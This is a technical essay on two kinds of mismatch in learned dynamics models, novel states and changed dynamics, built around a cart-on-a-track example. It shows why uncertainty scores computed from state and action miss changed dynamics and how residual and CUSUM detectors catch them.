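# Novel states and changed dynamics: two kinds of mismatch in learned dynamics models

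## Two ways a learned dynamics model can be wrong

A dynamics model predicts the state a machine will be in a moment from now, given its current state and an action. The state is the set of numbers that describes the machine, such as positions, speeds and joint angles, and the action is the command that the controller sends to the motors. Engineers often derive such models from the laws of mechanics. A learned dynamics model is instead a neural network or other regression model fitted to many recorded triples of state, action and next state. A controller can use the model to compare the predicted results of several actions before it sends one to the machine.

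A policy is the rule that selects an action in each state. In reinforcement learning, a program improves its policy by trial and reward. Researchers usually assume that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action, which is called the Markov property.

A model that fitted last month's data can fail today for two largely unrelated reasons. The machine may have entered states that never occurred in the data, or it may have changed, through wear, a heavier load or a weaker motor, so that the same command in the same state now produces a different result.

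### A cart on a straight track

A very simple machine is enough to show both. The state of the cart is its speed v, the action is the throttle setting u, and at each time step the new speed is

v' = v + 0.1(g·u − b·v)/m + noise

Here m is the mass, b the friction coefficient and g the actuator gain, which is the motor's force per unit of throttle. The noise has mean zero and standard deviation 0.01. During training, m = 1, b = 0.5 and g = 1. At full throttle, u = 1, the motor and friction balance at speed 2, so a cart that starts from rest produces data at speeds from 0 to 2 and almost none above that. The learned model takes only v and u as inputs. Mass, friction and gain are constant in the training data, and the model has no input that would show a change in them.

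Suppose someone tows the cart up to speed 5 and releases it at full throttle. The cart still obeys the same equation and slows to 4.85 on average. The model's prediction depends on how it extrapolates. A nearest-neighbour model copies the speed change from the most similar training example. Here that example is at speed 2, where the full-throttle change is zero, so the model predicts 5.00. The table compares this case with three changes to the cart at a speed the training data covered well. All values are averages over the noise, at u = 1.

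| Situation | Speed now | True next speed | Nearest-neighbour prediction | Observed minus predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal cart | 1 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 0 |
| Novel state | 5 | 4.85 | 5.00 | −0.15 |
| Double friction, b = 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.05 | −0.05 |
| Payload, m = 2 | 1 | 1.025 | 1.05 | −0.025 |
| Weak actuator, g = 0.5 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.05 | −0.05 |

A better model would remove the error at speed 5. The cart's true rule is linear in v and u, so a linear fit to a thousand steps, spread evenly over the training speeds and throttle settings, would typically miss by only about 0.002 there. A better model of the nominal cart would not fix the other three errors. Even a perfect one would still predict 1.05, and more data from the nominal cart would only reduce the model's uncertainty about that prediction.

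Double friction and the weak actuator happen to produce the same error at this speed and throttle. With the throttle closed, the extra friction still causes an error of 0.05 per step at v = 1, but the weak actuator causes none because it is producing no force.

### Splitting the distribution of transitions

Write p(s, a, s') for the distribution of the transitions that a machine produces, where s is the state, a the action and s' the next state. The chain rule of probability splits it in two:

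p(s, a, s') = p(s, a) · p(s' | s, a)

The factor p(s, a) describes how often each combination of state and action occurs, and p(s' | s, a) is the distribution of the next state given that combination. For the cart, this distribution is a bell curve of width 0.01 around the value from the equation. A dynamics model estimates p(s' | s, a), or just its average, and p(s, a) determines where the samples for the estimate lie.

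In covariate shift (novel states), p(s, a) differs between training and use while p(s' | s, a) stays the same. In conditional shift (changed dynamics), p(s' | s, a) differs, possibly at state-action pairs that the training data covered well. Either can occur without the other, so there are four cases, counting both and neither.

| | Same rule p(s' given s, a) | Different rule p(s' given s, a) |
|---|---|---|
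| **Same p(s, a)** | Neither: the nominal cart at speeds 0 to 2 | Changed dynamics: v = 1 with b = 1 |
| **Different p(s, a)** | Novel states: v = 5 with b = 0.5 | Both: v = 5 with b = 1 |

*Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), a review of methods for data whose statistics change over time, makes the same split. It lists a change in the inputs, a change in the rule from input to output, and a mixture of the two, and notes that both changes often occur together in real applications. One reason is that a change in the rule can also change the inputs. When the cart's friction doubles, for example, the speed it settles at under full throttle drops from 2 to 1, so the speeds that occur soon change too.

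Predictions can still be inaccurate in the "neither" cell. A model can be bad at v = 1 on an unchanged cart because it had too few parameters or because the fit went wrong. Also, not every change in p(s, a) is harmful. A cart that spends more time at speed 1.9 than it did in training meets the definition of novel states, but the model will still work there because it was trained on plenty of data at that speed. The dangerous cases are those where p(s, a) was close to zero during training.

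Researchers differ on what counts as a shift. In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) divide one step of interaction into five parts: the initial state, the observation, the choice of action, the transition and the reward. Their "transition-dynamics shift" is a change in p(s' | s, a), which is the same as changed dynamics. They don't count poor data coverage as a shift. When a policy improves through learning and begins to visit regions that the data barely cover, every mechanism that generates the data still works as before, so they treat the mismatch as a consequence of learning. This rule is sensible for identifying which part of a system changed, but the cause matters less for a dynamics model. A tow to speed 5 and a policy that has learned to reach speed 5 by itself both require predictions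 where there are no data, so both belong under novel states. Wibowo and colleagues also note that a discrepancy between a model and its environment doesn't prove that the environment changed, which also applies to dynamics models.

Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025) come closer to the two-way split in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*. They separate state-based out-of-distribution execution, in which an agent reaches a state it met too rarely in training, from environment-based execution, in which the transition function differs from the training one. Their state-based category is broader than novel states because it also includes states where the outcome is so random that the choice of action hardly matters. But if the training data contained the same randomness, neither p(s, a) nor p(s' | s, a) has changed, so there is no mismatch to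 detect.

Both definitions also depend on what the state includes. If a scale measures the cart's mass and the model takes that mass as an input, an unfamiliar payload counts as a novel state rather than a change in dynamics.

### Two families of warning signal

Users of a learned model want a measure that rises when its predictions become less accurate. These measures differ in their inputs.

An input-only signal uses only the current state and action, so it is available before the machine moves. The simplest such signal is the distance from the current state-action pair to the nearest one in the training data. Others estimate how dense the training data is around the current pair. On the towed cart, the distance is 3 units of speed. At v = 1, it is zero whether b is 0.5 or 1, because the calculation does not use friction.

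An outcome-based signal is available only after the next step, because it compares the state the machine reached with the state the model predicted. The simplest version is the residual, the observed next state minus the predicted one. Common refinements divide the residual by the model's predicted spread, or compute how probable the observed state was under the model. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) adds up deviations over many steps and raises an alarm when small errors in one direction accumulate. This is useful for detecting changes like the payload, whose error of 0.025 is only two and a half times the noise.

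Many input-only signals are meant to measure epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data and which more data would reduce. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the outcome itself. The cart's noise of 0.01 is aleatoric and would remain after a million runs, whereas a few runs at speed 5 would remove most of the epistemic uncertainty about that speed.

A popular way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to train an ensemble, a set of models fitted to the same data from different starting values. The models make similar predictions where data are plentiful but can differ elsewhere, so the spread of their predictions, called ensemble disagreement, serves as a warning. This works only if the models extrapolate differently. Five nearest-neighbour models of the cart would all predict about 5.00 at speed 5, so the ensemble disagreement would be low even though every prediction was wrong.

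In *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, Danesh and Fern (2021) studied simulated machines whose gravity, component masses or engine power changes partway through a run. They varied the starting conditions and training settings of their ensemble members to encourage diversity, but did not check how well the resulting ensemble captured epistemic uncertainty. Their warning score is the average distance between the members' predictions and the observation that followed, so it is outcome-based even though it uses an ensemble. An ensemble-based score can belong to either family, depending on whether it uses the observed next state.

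A Gaussian process (GP) is a regression method that gives every prediction a mean and a variance. It assumes how similar the outputs at two inputs should be, given the distance between the inputs. The variance is small near training data and, under the usual similarity assumptions, grows with distance from the data until it levels off. Used alone, the variance is an input-only signal. It can also scale the residual, which is the difference between the observed outcome and the predicted mean.

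Prashant and colleagues describe how the two kinds of evidence can conflict. They classify uncertainty as high or low, and the observed transition as probable or improbable under the training environment. When uncertainty is low but the transition is improbable, as with the cart at v = 1 after its friction doubles, they label the case out-of-distribution. When uncertainty is high but the transition is probable, they label it normal. These labels follow from how they define the problem, so the comparison clarifies the logic but does not measure how often either conflict occurs.

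Many experiments compare scores by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen anomalous step gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal step, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Suppose the cart is at v = 1 and u = 1 and the model has learned the nominal rule exactly. The size of the residual then separates payload steps from normal steps with an AUROC of about 0.93, and double-friction steps from normal steps with an AUROC above 0.999. Distance to the training data gives 0.5 in both cases. AUROC is convenient because it requires no alarm threshold, but it therefore does not measure how long an alarm takes or how often it is false. Danesh and Fern report both separately.

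### Where the terms come from

In statistics, a covariate is an input variable. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, considered sample surveys and designed experiments in which the sample's inputs follow a different distribution from those in the population of interest. He proposed weighting each data point during fitting by the ratio of the two input densities. He showed that, for large samples, this weighting is best when the model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters reproduces the true rule. When the model is correctly specified, equal weights are best despite the shift. The straight-line model of the cart is correctly specified, which is why its error at speed 5 is tiny. Weighting would not help the nearest-neighbour model, because its training data contain no steps at speed 5 to weight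 more heavily.

In a comment for *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, Shimodaira recalled that he had coined the name for his paper's title, and that a colleague's question about it had shown him it did not convey what he meant. He also noted that statisticians had long known the phenomenon as a form of selection bias.

In the opening chapter of the same book, Amos Storkey gives an example in which the rule stays the same. A public smoking ban changes how many people smoke and how much, but not the cancer risk of a person with given habits. Storkey adds that the inputs must be causes of the output, and that if the change acts through a hidden variable, the relation between input and output may change too. A dynamics model meets the first requirement almost by construction, since the state and action come before the next state. But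 payload and friction are hidden variables that can change how the next state depends on the state and action.

Computer scientists had come to hidden variables separately, through research on concept drift, in which a program learns from a stream of examples while the thing it is learning changes. In *Beyond incremental processing*, Schlimmer and Granger (1986) had a program learn to classify objects by size, colour and shape, then changed the definition of the concept from "red and squarish" to "small or circular". A large red square stopped being an example of the concept, although the square itself had not changed, and the program's performance dropped at once. Schlimmer and Granger wrote that when a prediction fails, the learner has to determine whether the failure is noise or the beginning of drift. This was their central difficulty, and it affects any signal based on outcomes.

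In the 1990s, Widmer and Kubat's *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts* traced such changes to a hidden context. In one of their examples, a program learned to move work away from overloaded computers. Whether a computer counted as overloaded depended on the mix of jobs, but the program received only the lengths of the processor and disk queues. Widmer and Kubat's learner could not observe the context directly either, so it tracked its own recent accuracy, in effect an outcome-based signal. When accuracy fell below a set level and kept falling, the learner automatically discarded a fifth of its stored examples.

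Later writers on concept drift call it virtual drift when only the inputs change and real drift when the rule relating inputs to outputs changes. *Tackling Virtual and Real Concept Drifts* (2021) points out that either kind can make a learned class boundary unsuitable, although only real drift moves the true boundary. According to *A Systems Theoretic Approach to Online Machine Learning* (2024), unsupervised methods, which use only the inputs, typically detect virtual drift, while supervised methods, which need the outputs, typically detect real drift.

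Researchers in imitation learning, where a program copies an expert's behaviour, use "covariate shift" differently. In *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Behavioral Cloning via Robust Stationary Distribution Correction* (2026), the input is the state and the output is the expert's action, so the rule that stays fixed is the expert's policy. In a dynamics model, the action is one of the inputs, and the rule is how the machine behaves.

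Control engineers were comparing predictions with outcomes long before this vocabulary existed. Willsky (1975), in *A survey of design methods for failure detection in dynamic systems*, covers ways to detect abrupt changes such as component failures. Some of these are statistical tests on a filter's innovations, an older name for residuals, which are the differences between the measurements and the filter's predictions. Willsky (1984), in *Detection of Abrupt Changes in Dynamic Systems*, describes two main classes of methods, those based on residuals and those that run several filters in parallel. Lou, Willsky and Verghese (1983), in *Optimally Robust Redundancy Relations for Failure Detection in Uncertain Systems*, state more generally that every failure detection method relies on known relations among the measured variables and detects a failure when the measurements no longer satisfy them.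 If a relation is inaccurate, a healthy machine will violate it too. With a learned model, this happens most easily in novel states. The towed cart, for example, works perfectly but produces a residual three times as large as the cart with double friction.

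## Why signals computed from state and action miss changed dynamics

For the cart at v = 1, distance to the training data separated changed steps from normal ones no better than chance. A more sophisticated distance measure would not have helped, because any score that depends only on the state and action has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 when the dynamics change but the distribution of state-action pairs does not.

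### The proof

Let g(s, a) be a score that someone fitted before the change and has left alone since. Normal steps follow p(s, a) · p(s' | s, a). After the change, steps follow p(s, a) · q(s' | s, a), where q is the new rule. An alarm sounds when g(s, a) exceeds a threshold c. After the change, the probability of an alarm is

P(g > c) = ∫ p(s, a) [∫ q(s' | s, a) ds'] ds da

where the outer integral runs over the pairs with g(s, a) > c. The inner integral equals 1 for every possible q, because the machine always ends up in some next state. What remains is the probability of those pairs under p(s, a), which is the same as before the change. At every threshold, then, the score raises alarms equally often on changed steps and on normal ones.

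Let X be the score of a random normal step and Y the score of a random changed step. The AUROC is P(Y > X) + ½P(Y = X). Since X and Y have the same distribution, P(Y > X) = P(X > Y). These two probabilities and P(Y = X) add up to 1, so the AUROC is ½.

This is true regardless of the size of the change, the complexity of g or the amount of training data. Even if the cart's motor fell off, the value of g would stay the same until the cart's speed changed.

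The proof requires the distribution of state-action pairs to stay the same. It does on the first step after a fault, because the machine is still in a state it reached while healthy. Over the following steps, the fault may move the machine into new states, and the score may then respond to them.

The proof also covers only scores computed from a single state-action pair. Each state is the outcome of the previous step, so a score over a window of successive states contains outcomes, even if it isn't called a residual. Whether a fault counts as changed dynamics also depends on which action the score uses. In *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) give their detectors the action the policy commanded, which after an actuator fault can differ from the action the machine executed. A weak motor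 is then a change in the dynamics. If the detectors instead received the force the motor delivered, the fault would appear in their inputs.

Hallberg Szabadváry (2026), in *Information-Geometric Blind Spots of Conformal Test Martingales*, proved a related result for a family of tests that monitor a stream of scores for signs of change. If the observations are independent and the scores keep the same distribution, these tests cannot detect a change in the underlying data, however large. Hallberg Szabadváry trained a classifier on handwritten digits, used its highest class probability as the score, and then replaced each digit with a handwritten letter that had nearly the same score. The test could not distinguish the letters from the digits, although it quickly detected letters drawn at random. Successive states of a machine are not independent, so the theorem does not apply directly to a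 whole run. The AUROC proof avoids this problem because it concerns single steps.

Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, checked the same point on 1.37 million loans. Four monitors tracked the inputs and outputs of a credit-scoring model but not whether borrowers repaid. When the inputs changed, a standard index of input drift rose by up to 1.84, and a common industry rule treats 0.2 as drift. When only the relation between inputs and repayment changed, every monitor's reading stayed exactly the same in every time window. This was certain in advance, since a number computed without the outcomes cannot depend on them, so the experiment mainly confirms that no outcomes leaked into the monitors.

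### Six scores and what goes into them

The proof applies to most uncertainty measures commonly used with dynamics models. In the table, x is the pair (s, a) and xᵢ is a training pair.

| Score | Formula | What training supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | −log[(1/(n·hᵈ)) Σᵢ K((x − xᵢ)/h)] | The n training pairs and a width h |
| Mahalanobis distance | (x − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (x − μ) | The mean μ and covariance C of the training pairs |
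| Nearest-neighbour distance | minᵢ ‖x − xᵢ‖ | The training pairs |
| GP variance | k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k(x) | The training pairs, a kernel k and a noise variance σ² |
| Ensemble disagreement | (1/M) Σₘ ‖fₘ(x) − f̄(x)‖² | M fitted models fₘ, whose average is f̄ |
| Predicted noise variance | σ_θ²(x) | The weights θ of a fitted network |

The observed next state s' appears in none of them.

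Kernel density places a small bump on every training pair and adds up the bumps at x. The score is high where the sum is low. Mahalanobis distance measures how far x lies from the average training pair, relative to the spread of the data. If the cart's training data evenly cover speeds v from 0 to 2 and throttle settings u from 0 to 1, the variances are 1/3 and 1/12. The squared distance at v = 5, u = 1 is then 4²/(1/3) + 0.5²/(1/12) = 51. At v = 1, u = 1 it is 3, both before and after the friction doubles.

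*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics* (Iten, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses the GP formula for its dynamics model. The kernel k gives the assumed similarity between the outputs at two inputs. The vector k(x) lists the similarities between x and each training input, and the matrix K lists those among the training inputs. The GP's mean prediction is k(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y, where y is the list of next states observed in training. The variance formula does not contain any observed next states, not even those in y.

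Ensemble disagreement also depends only on state and action, even though every member predicts a next state. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes it explicitly as a function u(s, a), and the formula compares the predictions only with one another. After the cart's friction doubles, members that had learned the nominal rule well all still predict 1.05 at v = 1, u = 1, and all are wrong. According to *Biased Dreams* (2026), researchers typically interpret agreement among an ensemble's members as a sign that the model approximates the environment well. That inference is valid only if the environment is the one that produced the training data.

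A network can also predict its own noise. It has two outputs, a mean μ_θ(x) and a variance σ_θ²(x), and training minimises

(s' − μ_θ(x))² / (2σ_θ²(x)) + ½ log σ_θ²(x)

over the recorded steps. Next states shape the weights during training, but in use the network computes the variance from x alone.

A small change in definition can turn a score computed from state and action into an outcome-based one. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), a benchmark of detectors for reinforcement learning, allows Mahalanobis distance to use the vector (s, a, s') instead of (s, a), and the proof does not apply to that version. Two other scores, like Danesh and Fern's, use an ensemble but are outcome-based. One, also in *OOD-RL-Bench*, samples predictions from a probabilistic ensemble and takes the smallest squared distance to the observed next state. The other, in *TRIAGE* (2026), is called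 "epistemic" but compares an ensemble's mean prediction with the observed transition.

The benchmark paper also claims that ensemble members often disagree more in regions with weak training support or shifted dynamics. The proof shows that shifted dynamics cannot increase disagreement in a frozen ensemble unless the inputs shift as well. Prashant and colleagues are more accurate when they describe a shift in transition dynamics as undetectable by uncertainty estimation, but in the same passage they list friction and gravity among the changes it handles. It can handle those changes only through the unfamiliar states they lead to.

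This matters for controllers that act on uncertainty. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, builds on earlier work that restricts a model's simulated runs to a "sufficiently certain" set of state-action pairs. If the machine changes and the model does not, the set stays the same, and the controller keeps using predictions that have become wrong.

### Retraining on data from the changed machine

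The discussion so far has assumed that the score is not updated, but engineers often refit a model as new data arrive. Data from a changed machine include the new outcomes. In a GP with fixed hyperparameters, refitting on these data lowers the model's uncertainty, even when the new outcomes conflict with the old ones.

Take a GP with prior mean 0, prior variance 1 and noise variance 0.01, and let every observation fall at a single input. With n observations, the formulas reduce to

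variance = 0.01/(n + 0.01)

mean = (sum of the observed outcomes)/(n + 0.01)

After ten observations of 0 at one input, the model's prediction has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 0.032. The machine then changes so that the true outcome at this input is 1, and the model is updated on ten observations of 1. The mean moves to about 0.5 and the standard deviation drops to 0.022, which leaves the true outcome about 22 standard deviations from the mean. The standard deviation would also have dropped to 0.022 if the machine had not changed and the ten new observations had been 0.

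More data corrects this only slowly. With N observations in total, ten of them old, the error is about 10/N and the standard deviation about 0.1/√N. The true value is therefore about 100/√N standard deviations from the estimate, which falls to two only when N reaches 2,500.

*Student-t Processes as Alternatives to Gaussian Processes* (2014) calls this independence from the observations "a somewhat disappointing feature" of the GP. It holds only for a given kernel and noise level. In practice, people usually choose those settings by maximising the probability of the observed outcomes, so the conflict does affect the predicted uncertainty. Refitting the noise variance in the example to all twenty observations raises it from 0.01 to about 0.26, because this model can only account for zeros and ones at the same input with large noise. The standard deviation of the prediction rises to 0.11, which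 gives some warning, but the truth is still more than four standard deviations away.

A Student-t process, a relative of the GP with heavier tails, responds to the conflicting outcomes without refitting. It multiplies the GP variance by (ν + β − 2)/(ν + n − 2), where ν sets how heavy the tails are and β measures how badly the outcomes fit the kernel and noise level. A good fit gives β close to n. Here β is about 500 and n is 20, so with ν = 5 the variance grows about 22-fold. But the factor is the same at every input, so it doesn't show where the conflict is.

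| Data and method | Mean | Standard deviation | Distance to the truth, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 old observations | 0 | 0.032 | 32 |
| 10 old and 10 new | 0.50 | 0.022 | 22 |
| 10 old and 10 new, noise refitted | 0.49 | 0.11 | 4.4 |
| 10 old and 10 new, Student-t with ν = 5 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 4.8 |
| 10 new only | 1.00 | 0.032 | 0.03 |

For ensembles, the effect of retraining depends on how the members differ. He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, split the prediction of a trained, very wide network into two parts. One part contains the outcomes and is identical for every member. The other contains only the training inputs and the member's random starting values. New outcomes therefore shift all the members by the same amount and leave their spread as it was. If each member also receives a suitable random function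 at the start, the variance takes a compact form, which Zanger, Van der Vaart and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Similarity Distillation*, write as

Θ(x, x) − Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ Θ(X, x)

This is the GP variance formula without the noise term. X is the set of training inputs, and Θ measures how similar two inputs are by comparing the network's gradients at them.

Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* by comparing ensembles with random network distillation. This method trains one network to match the output of another whose weights are random and fixed, and uses the error as a measure of novelty. It needs the training inputs but not the outcomes. Zanger and colleagues prove that, up to a constant factor, its expected squared error equals the variance of an ensemble of the same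 architecture. The ensemble's variance therefore cannot depend on the outcomes either.

These theorems assume infinitely wide networks that train to convergence with a squared loss and differ only in their starting values. Practical ensembles often break the last condition. OOD-RL-Bench, for instance, trains each ensemble member on its own random resample of the data. With ten zeros and ten ones, some members would draw more ones than others, and their averages would have a standard deviation of about 0.11. Disagreement after retraining would then reflect part of the conflict, much as the refitted GP does.

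A network that learns its own noise level would fit a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25 to the same twenty observations. Its noise output rises sharply, so someone who compares it before and after retraining could notice the change. But a healthy machine whose outcome was 0 or 1 at random would produce the same fit. Only the order of the observations distinguishes the two cases, and ordinary training ignores that order. The noise output is usually called aleatoric, which is misleading here because removing the ten old observations would eliminate the spread.

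### A separate term for drift

Iten and colleagues describe the same difficulty as a "stale data problem". Old samples pull the mean towards dynamics that no longer hold, while the variance is still computed as if one unchanging function had produced all the data. They make this precise with an error bound.

They study a machine that runs in episodes and whose dynamics may change from one episode to the next. Write f for the true dynamics, one component of the next state at a time, and z for a state-action pair. If f never changes, a standard result for GPs holds with probability at least 1 − δ at every z:

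|f(z) − μ(z)| ≤ β·σ(z)

Here μ and σ are the GP's mean and standard deviation. The factor β grows with the noise, with how much information the data could provide about f, and with a bound B on the norm of f. The kernel defines this norm, which is large for functions that vary more sharply than the kernel implies. Under these conditions, the GP's uncertainty does bound its error.

Now let fᵢ be the dynamics in episode i, and fit the GP to episodes m to n − 1 for use in episode n. Their Lemma 1, which adapts a 2021 result by Zhou and Shroff, becomes

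|fₙ(z) − μ(z)| ≤ β·σ(z) + ξ·(‖fₘ₊₁ − fₘ‖ + … + ‖fₙ − fₙ₋₁‖)

The added term sums the changes in the dynamics since the oldest episode in the data. It does not depend on the state-action pair z, so it is equally large at familiar and unfamiliar pairs, and a planner cannot reduce it by steering towards states where σ is small. The variance does not help estimate this term, so computing the bound requires knowing or assuming how much the machine has changed.

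The coefficient ξ grows with the number of episodes in the data, so this bound includes a penalty for keeping old data that is absent from the stationary bound. However, the bound is very loose. In the single-input example, with the old and new observations as two episodes, ξ is about 550, so the drift term is at least 550, while the actual error is 0.5. The lemma is more useful for separating the two sources of error than for measuring either.

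Their remedy is to discard old data: one version of their algorithm empties the data buffer every H episodes, and another keeps only the most recent w. In the single-input example, discarding the ten old observations raises the standard deviation from 0.022 to 0.032 and cuts the error from 0.5 to 0.001, so the model becomes less certain but far more accurate. If the machine has not changed, discarding data only wastes it, so a small H suits a machine that changes quickly and a large H suits a stable one. H or w is set in advance, and the GP variance does not affect when data is discarded. Both versions also performed better than the usual approach when Iten and colleagues weakened the actuators in simulation and on a small remote-controlled car.

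### Why the same scores can respond to novel states

When the machine enters unfamiliar states, x changes, so a function of x can change too. In the GP formula, as x moves away from the data, the similarities in k(x) shrink towards zero under the usual kernels, so the subtracted term vanishes and the variance returns to its prior value k(x, x). The earlier example had ten observations at one input. With the common kernel exp(−r²/(2ℓ²)), where r is the distance between two inputs and the length scale ℓ is 1, the standard deviation is 0.032 at the observed input, 0.80 at distance 1 and almost exactly 1 at distance 3.

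Whether the error grows in the same way depends on the true dynamics. With ℓ = 10 instead, the standard deviation at distance 3 is only 0.30, which is reasonable if the dynamics vary slowly but overconfident otherwise. The bound B in the stationary result is an assumption of this kind, and data from familiar states cannot fully verify it.

Suppose the cart has a governor that cuts the motor above speed 3. The governor was always there, so the rule has not changed, but no training step triggered it. At v = 5 and u = 1 the cart slows to 4.75, while the linear model predicts 4.85 with a standard error of about 0.002. That error is about fifty standard errors. Distance to the training data would still flag this input, because it does not depend on any assumption about how the dynamics extrapolate. For the same reason, it would also flag this input on a cart without a governor, where the linear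 prediction is almost perfect.

Ensembles also need diversity, which the five nearest-neighbour models of the cart lacked. Training makes the members agree where there are data, but nothing in the usual loss makes them disagree elsewhere. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), on networks that replace engineering simulations, warns that highly correlated members give narrow uncertainty estimates even when their shared prediction is inaccurate, and that users have to check for diversity empirically.

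Such checks sometimes fail. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) examined ensembles of graph neural networks. The members had different weights but computed nearly the same function, and they continued to agree under covariate shift even as their errors grew.

*The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) found a more gradual failure in models that predict learned features instead of measured states. Disagreement ranked the prediction errors fairly well when the actions came from the task policy (correlation 0.678), but hardly at all when the actions were random (0.027). In a follow-up test, the ranking got worse as either the starting situations or the actions moved further from the training data. Combining disagreement with a measure of closeness to the training data ranked the errors better overall than disagreement alone.

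## Detecting changed dynamics by comparing predictions with outcomes

When a fault leaves the inputs unchanged, only a score that includes the observed next state can respond to it. According to *Time to Retrain?* (2024), drift detectors that work without labels (the correct outputs) assume that the inputs and the rule linking them to outputs often change together. Late labels cause a similar problem. Slides from IncrLearn summarise a 2010 analysis by Indrė Žliobaitė, in which the chance of detecting a change before the labels arrive depends on how the change affected both the inputs and the rule.

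*Flexible and Efficient* (2025) describes labelling as slow, costly and sometimes impossible. A lender, for example, may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays. For a dynamics model, however, the label is the next state, which the machine's own sensors measure one time step later. The hard part is deciding whether the difference between the predicted and measured states is larger than noise and ordinary model error would produce.

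### Scores for a single step

A residual of −0.05 is large for the cart only because the noise is 0.01. The standardised residual divides by the model's predicted standard deviation:

z = (s' − μ(s, a)) / σ(s, a)

At v = 1 and full throttle, doubling the friction gives an average z of −5, and a payload of m = 2 gives −2.5. For a state with several components, the usual score is rᵀC⁻¹r, where r is the vector of residuals and C is the predicted covariance matrix. This is a Mahalanobis distance from the prediction instead of from the average training pair.

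The negative log-likelihood is high when the observed state was improbable under the model. For a normal distribution it equals

−log p(s' | s, a) = z²/2 + log σ(s, a) + a constant

If σ is the same everywhere, this score ranks steps by the size of z. If σ varies, the score also depends on log σ(s, a), which is an input-only signal. Suppose the cart rattled above speed 1.5, raising the noise there to 0.1, and the model had learned this correctly. A fast step that ended exactly where the model predicted would then get the same score as a slow step that missed by 2.1 standard deviations. A single threshold would therefore produce many more false alarms at high speed.

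Squaring z also discards its sign, which makes small changes much harder to detect. A shift of a quarter of a standard deviation in z raises the average of z²/2 by only 0.03, while z²/2 has a standard deviation of 0.7.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (2023) introduced a third score, based on a probabilistic ensemble dynamics model (PEDM). In Mittag and colleagues' version in OOD-RL-Bench, each of M networks predicts a Gaussian distribution for the next state and draws K samples from it. The score is the squared distance from the observed state to the nearest of the M·K samples. They set the alarm threshold at the highest score among held-out normal transitions. In later work, they still treat PEDM as the strongest baseline in their suite that takes the action into account.

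The nearest-sample score stays small whenever the outcome falls among the samples, so ordinary randomness and small shifts rarely produce a high value. For example, if friction on the cart rises from 0.5 to 0.6 at v = 1, z moves by one. With a perfectly learned model, the signed residual then separates changed steps from normal ones with an AUROC of 0.76. Its absolute value gives 0.64, and the distance to the nearest of fifty samples gives a little under 0.6.

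### Adding up small errors

None of these scores is much use on a single step if the shift is only as large as the noise. At v = 1 and u = 0.5, the cart's motor and friction balance, so the model predicts that the speed will stay at 1. After friction rises to 0.6, the average next speed is 0.99. An alarm that sounds when a single residual exceeds three standard deviations takes 44 steps on average to detect this shift, according to figures from JMP, a maker of statistical software.

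CUSUM reacts faster because it carries evidence from one step to the next. Extra friction makes the residuals negative, so the sum here counts negative residuals as positive evidence:

C_t = max(0, C_{t−1} − z_t − k), starting from C₀ = 0

The constant k is the slack. An alarm sounds when C_t exceeds a threshold h. With k = 0.5, each step on the healthy cart lowers the sum by 0.5 on average, and the maximum stops it from falling below zero. With b = 0.6, the average of −z is 1, so each step raises the sum by 0.5 on average, and the sum reaches h = 5 after about ten steps.

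The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* sets the slack to half the shift that the user wants to detect. This choice suits normal noise because each z then adds −z − ½ to the sum, which is exactly the log of the ratio of z's probability on the changed cart to its probability on the healthy one. The sum therefore accumulates the log-likelihood ratio between the two hypotheses.

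SAS, another maker of statistical software, publishes a table of average run lengths, the mean number of steps before an alarm. The SAS value for this case is 10.38, which agrees with the rough calculation. The table below compares the SAS figures for k = 0.5 and h = 5 with JMP's figures for the single-step alarm. A two-sided CUSUM keeps a separate sum for each direction.

| Friction b | Shift, in standard deviations | Single-step alarm | CUSUM, one-sided | CUSUM, two-sided |
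|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (healthy) | 0 | 370 | 931 | 465 |
| 0.525 | 0.25 | 281 | 142 | 139 |
| 0.55 | 0.5 | 155 | 38 | 38 |
| 0.575 | 0.75 | 82 | 17 | 17 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 44 | 10.4 | 10.4 |

The top row gives the average interval between false alarms. A factory that measures one part an hour could tolerate a false alarm every 931 steps. If each step of the cart lasts a tenth of a second, 931 steps is about a minute and a half, which is far too often. Raising the threshold h makes false alarms much rarer while adding little delay. In the SAS table, going from h = 4 to 5 to 6 lengthens the false-alarm interval from 335 to 931 to 2,553 steps, while the delay for a one-standard-deviation shift grows from 8.4 to 10.4 to 12.4 steps. Each extra unit multiplies the interval by about 2.7 and adds two steps of delay. Extrapolating to h = 10 gives roughly one false alarm in four hours and a delay of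 two seconds.

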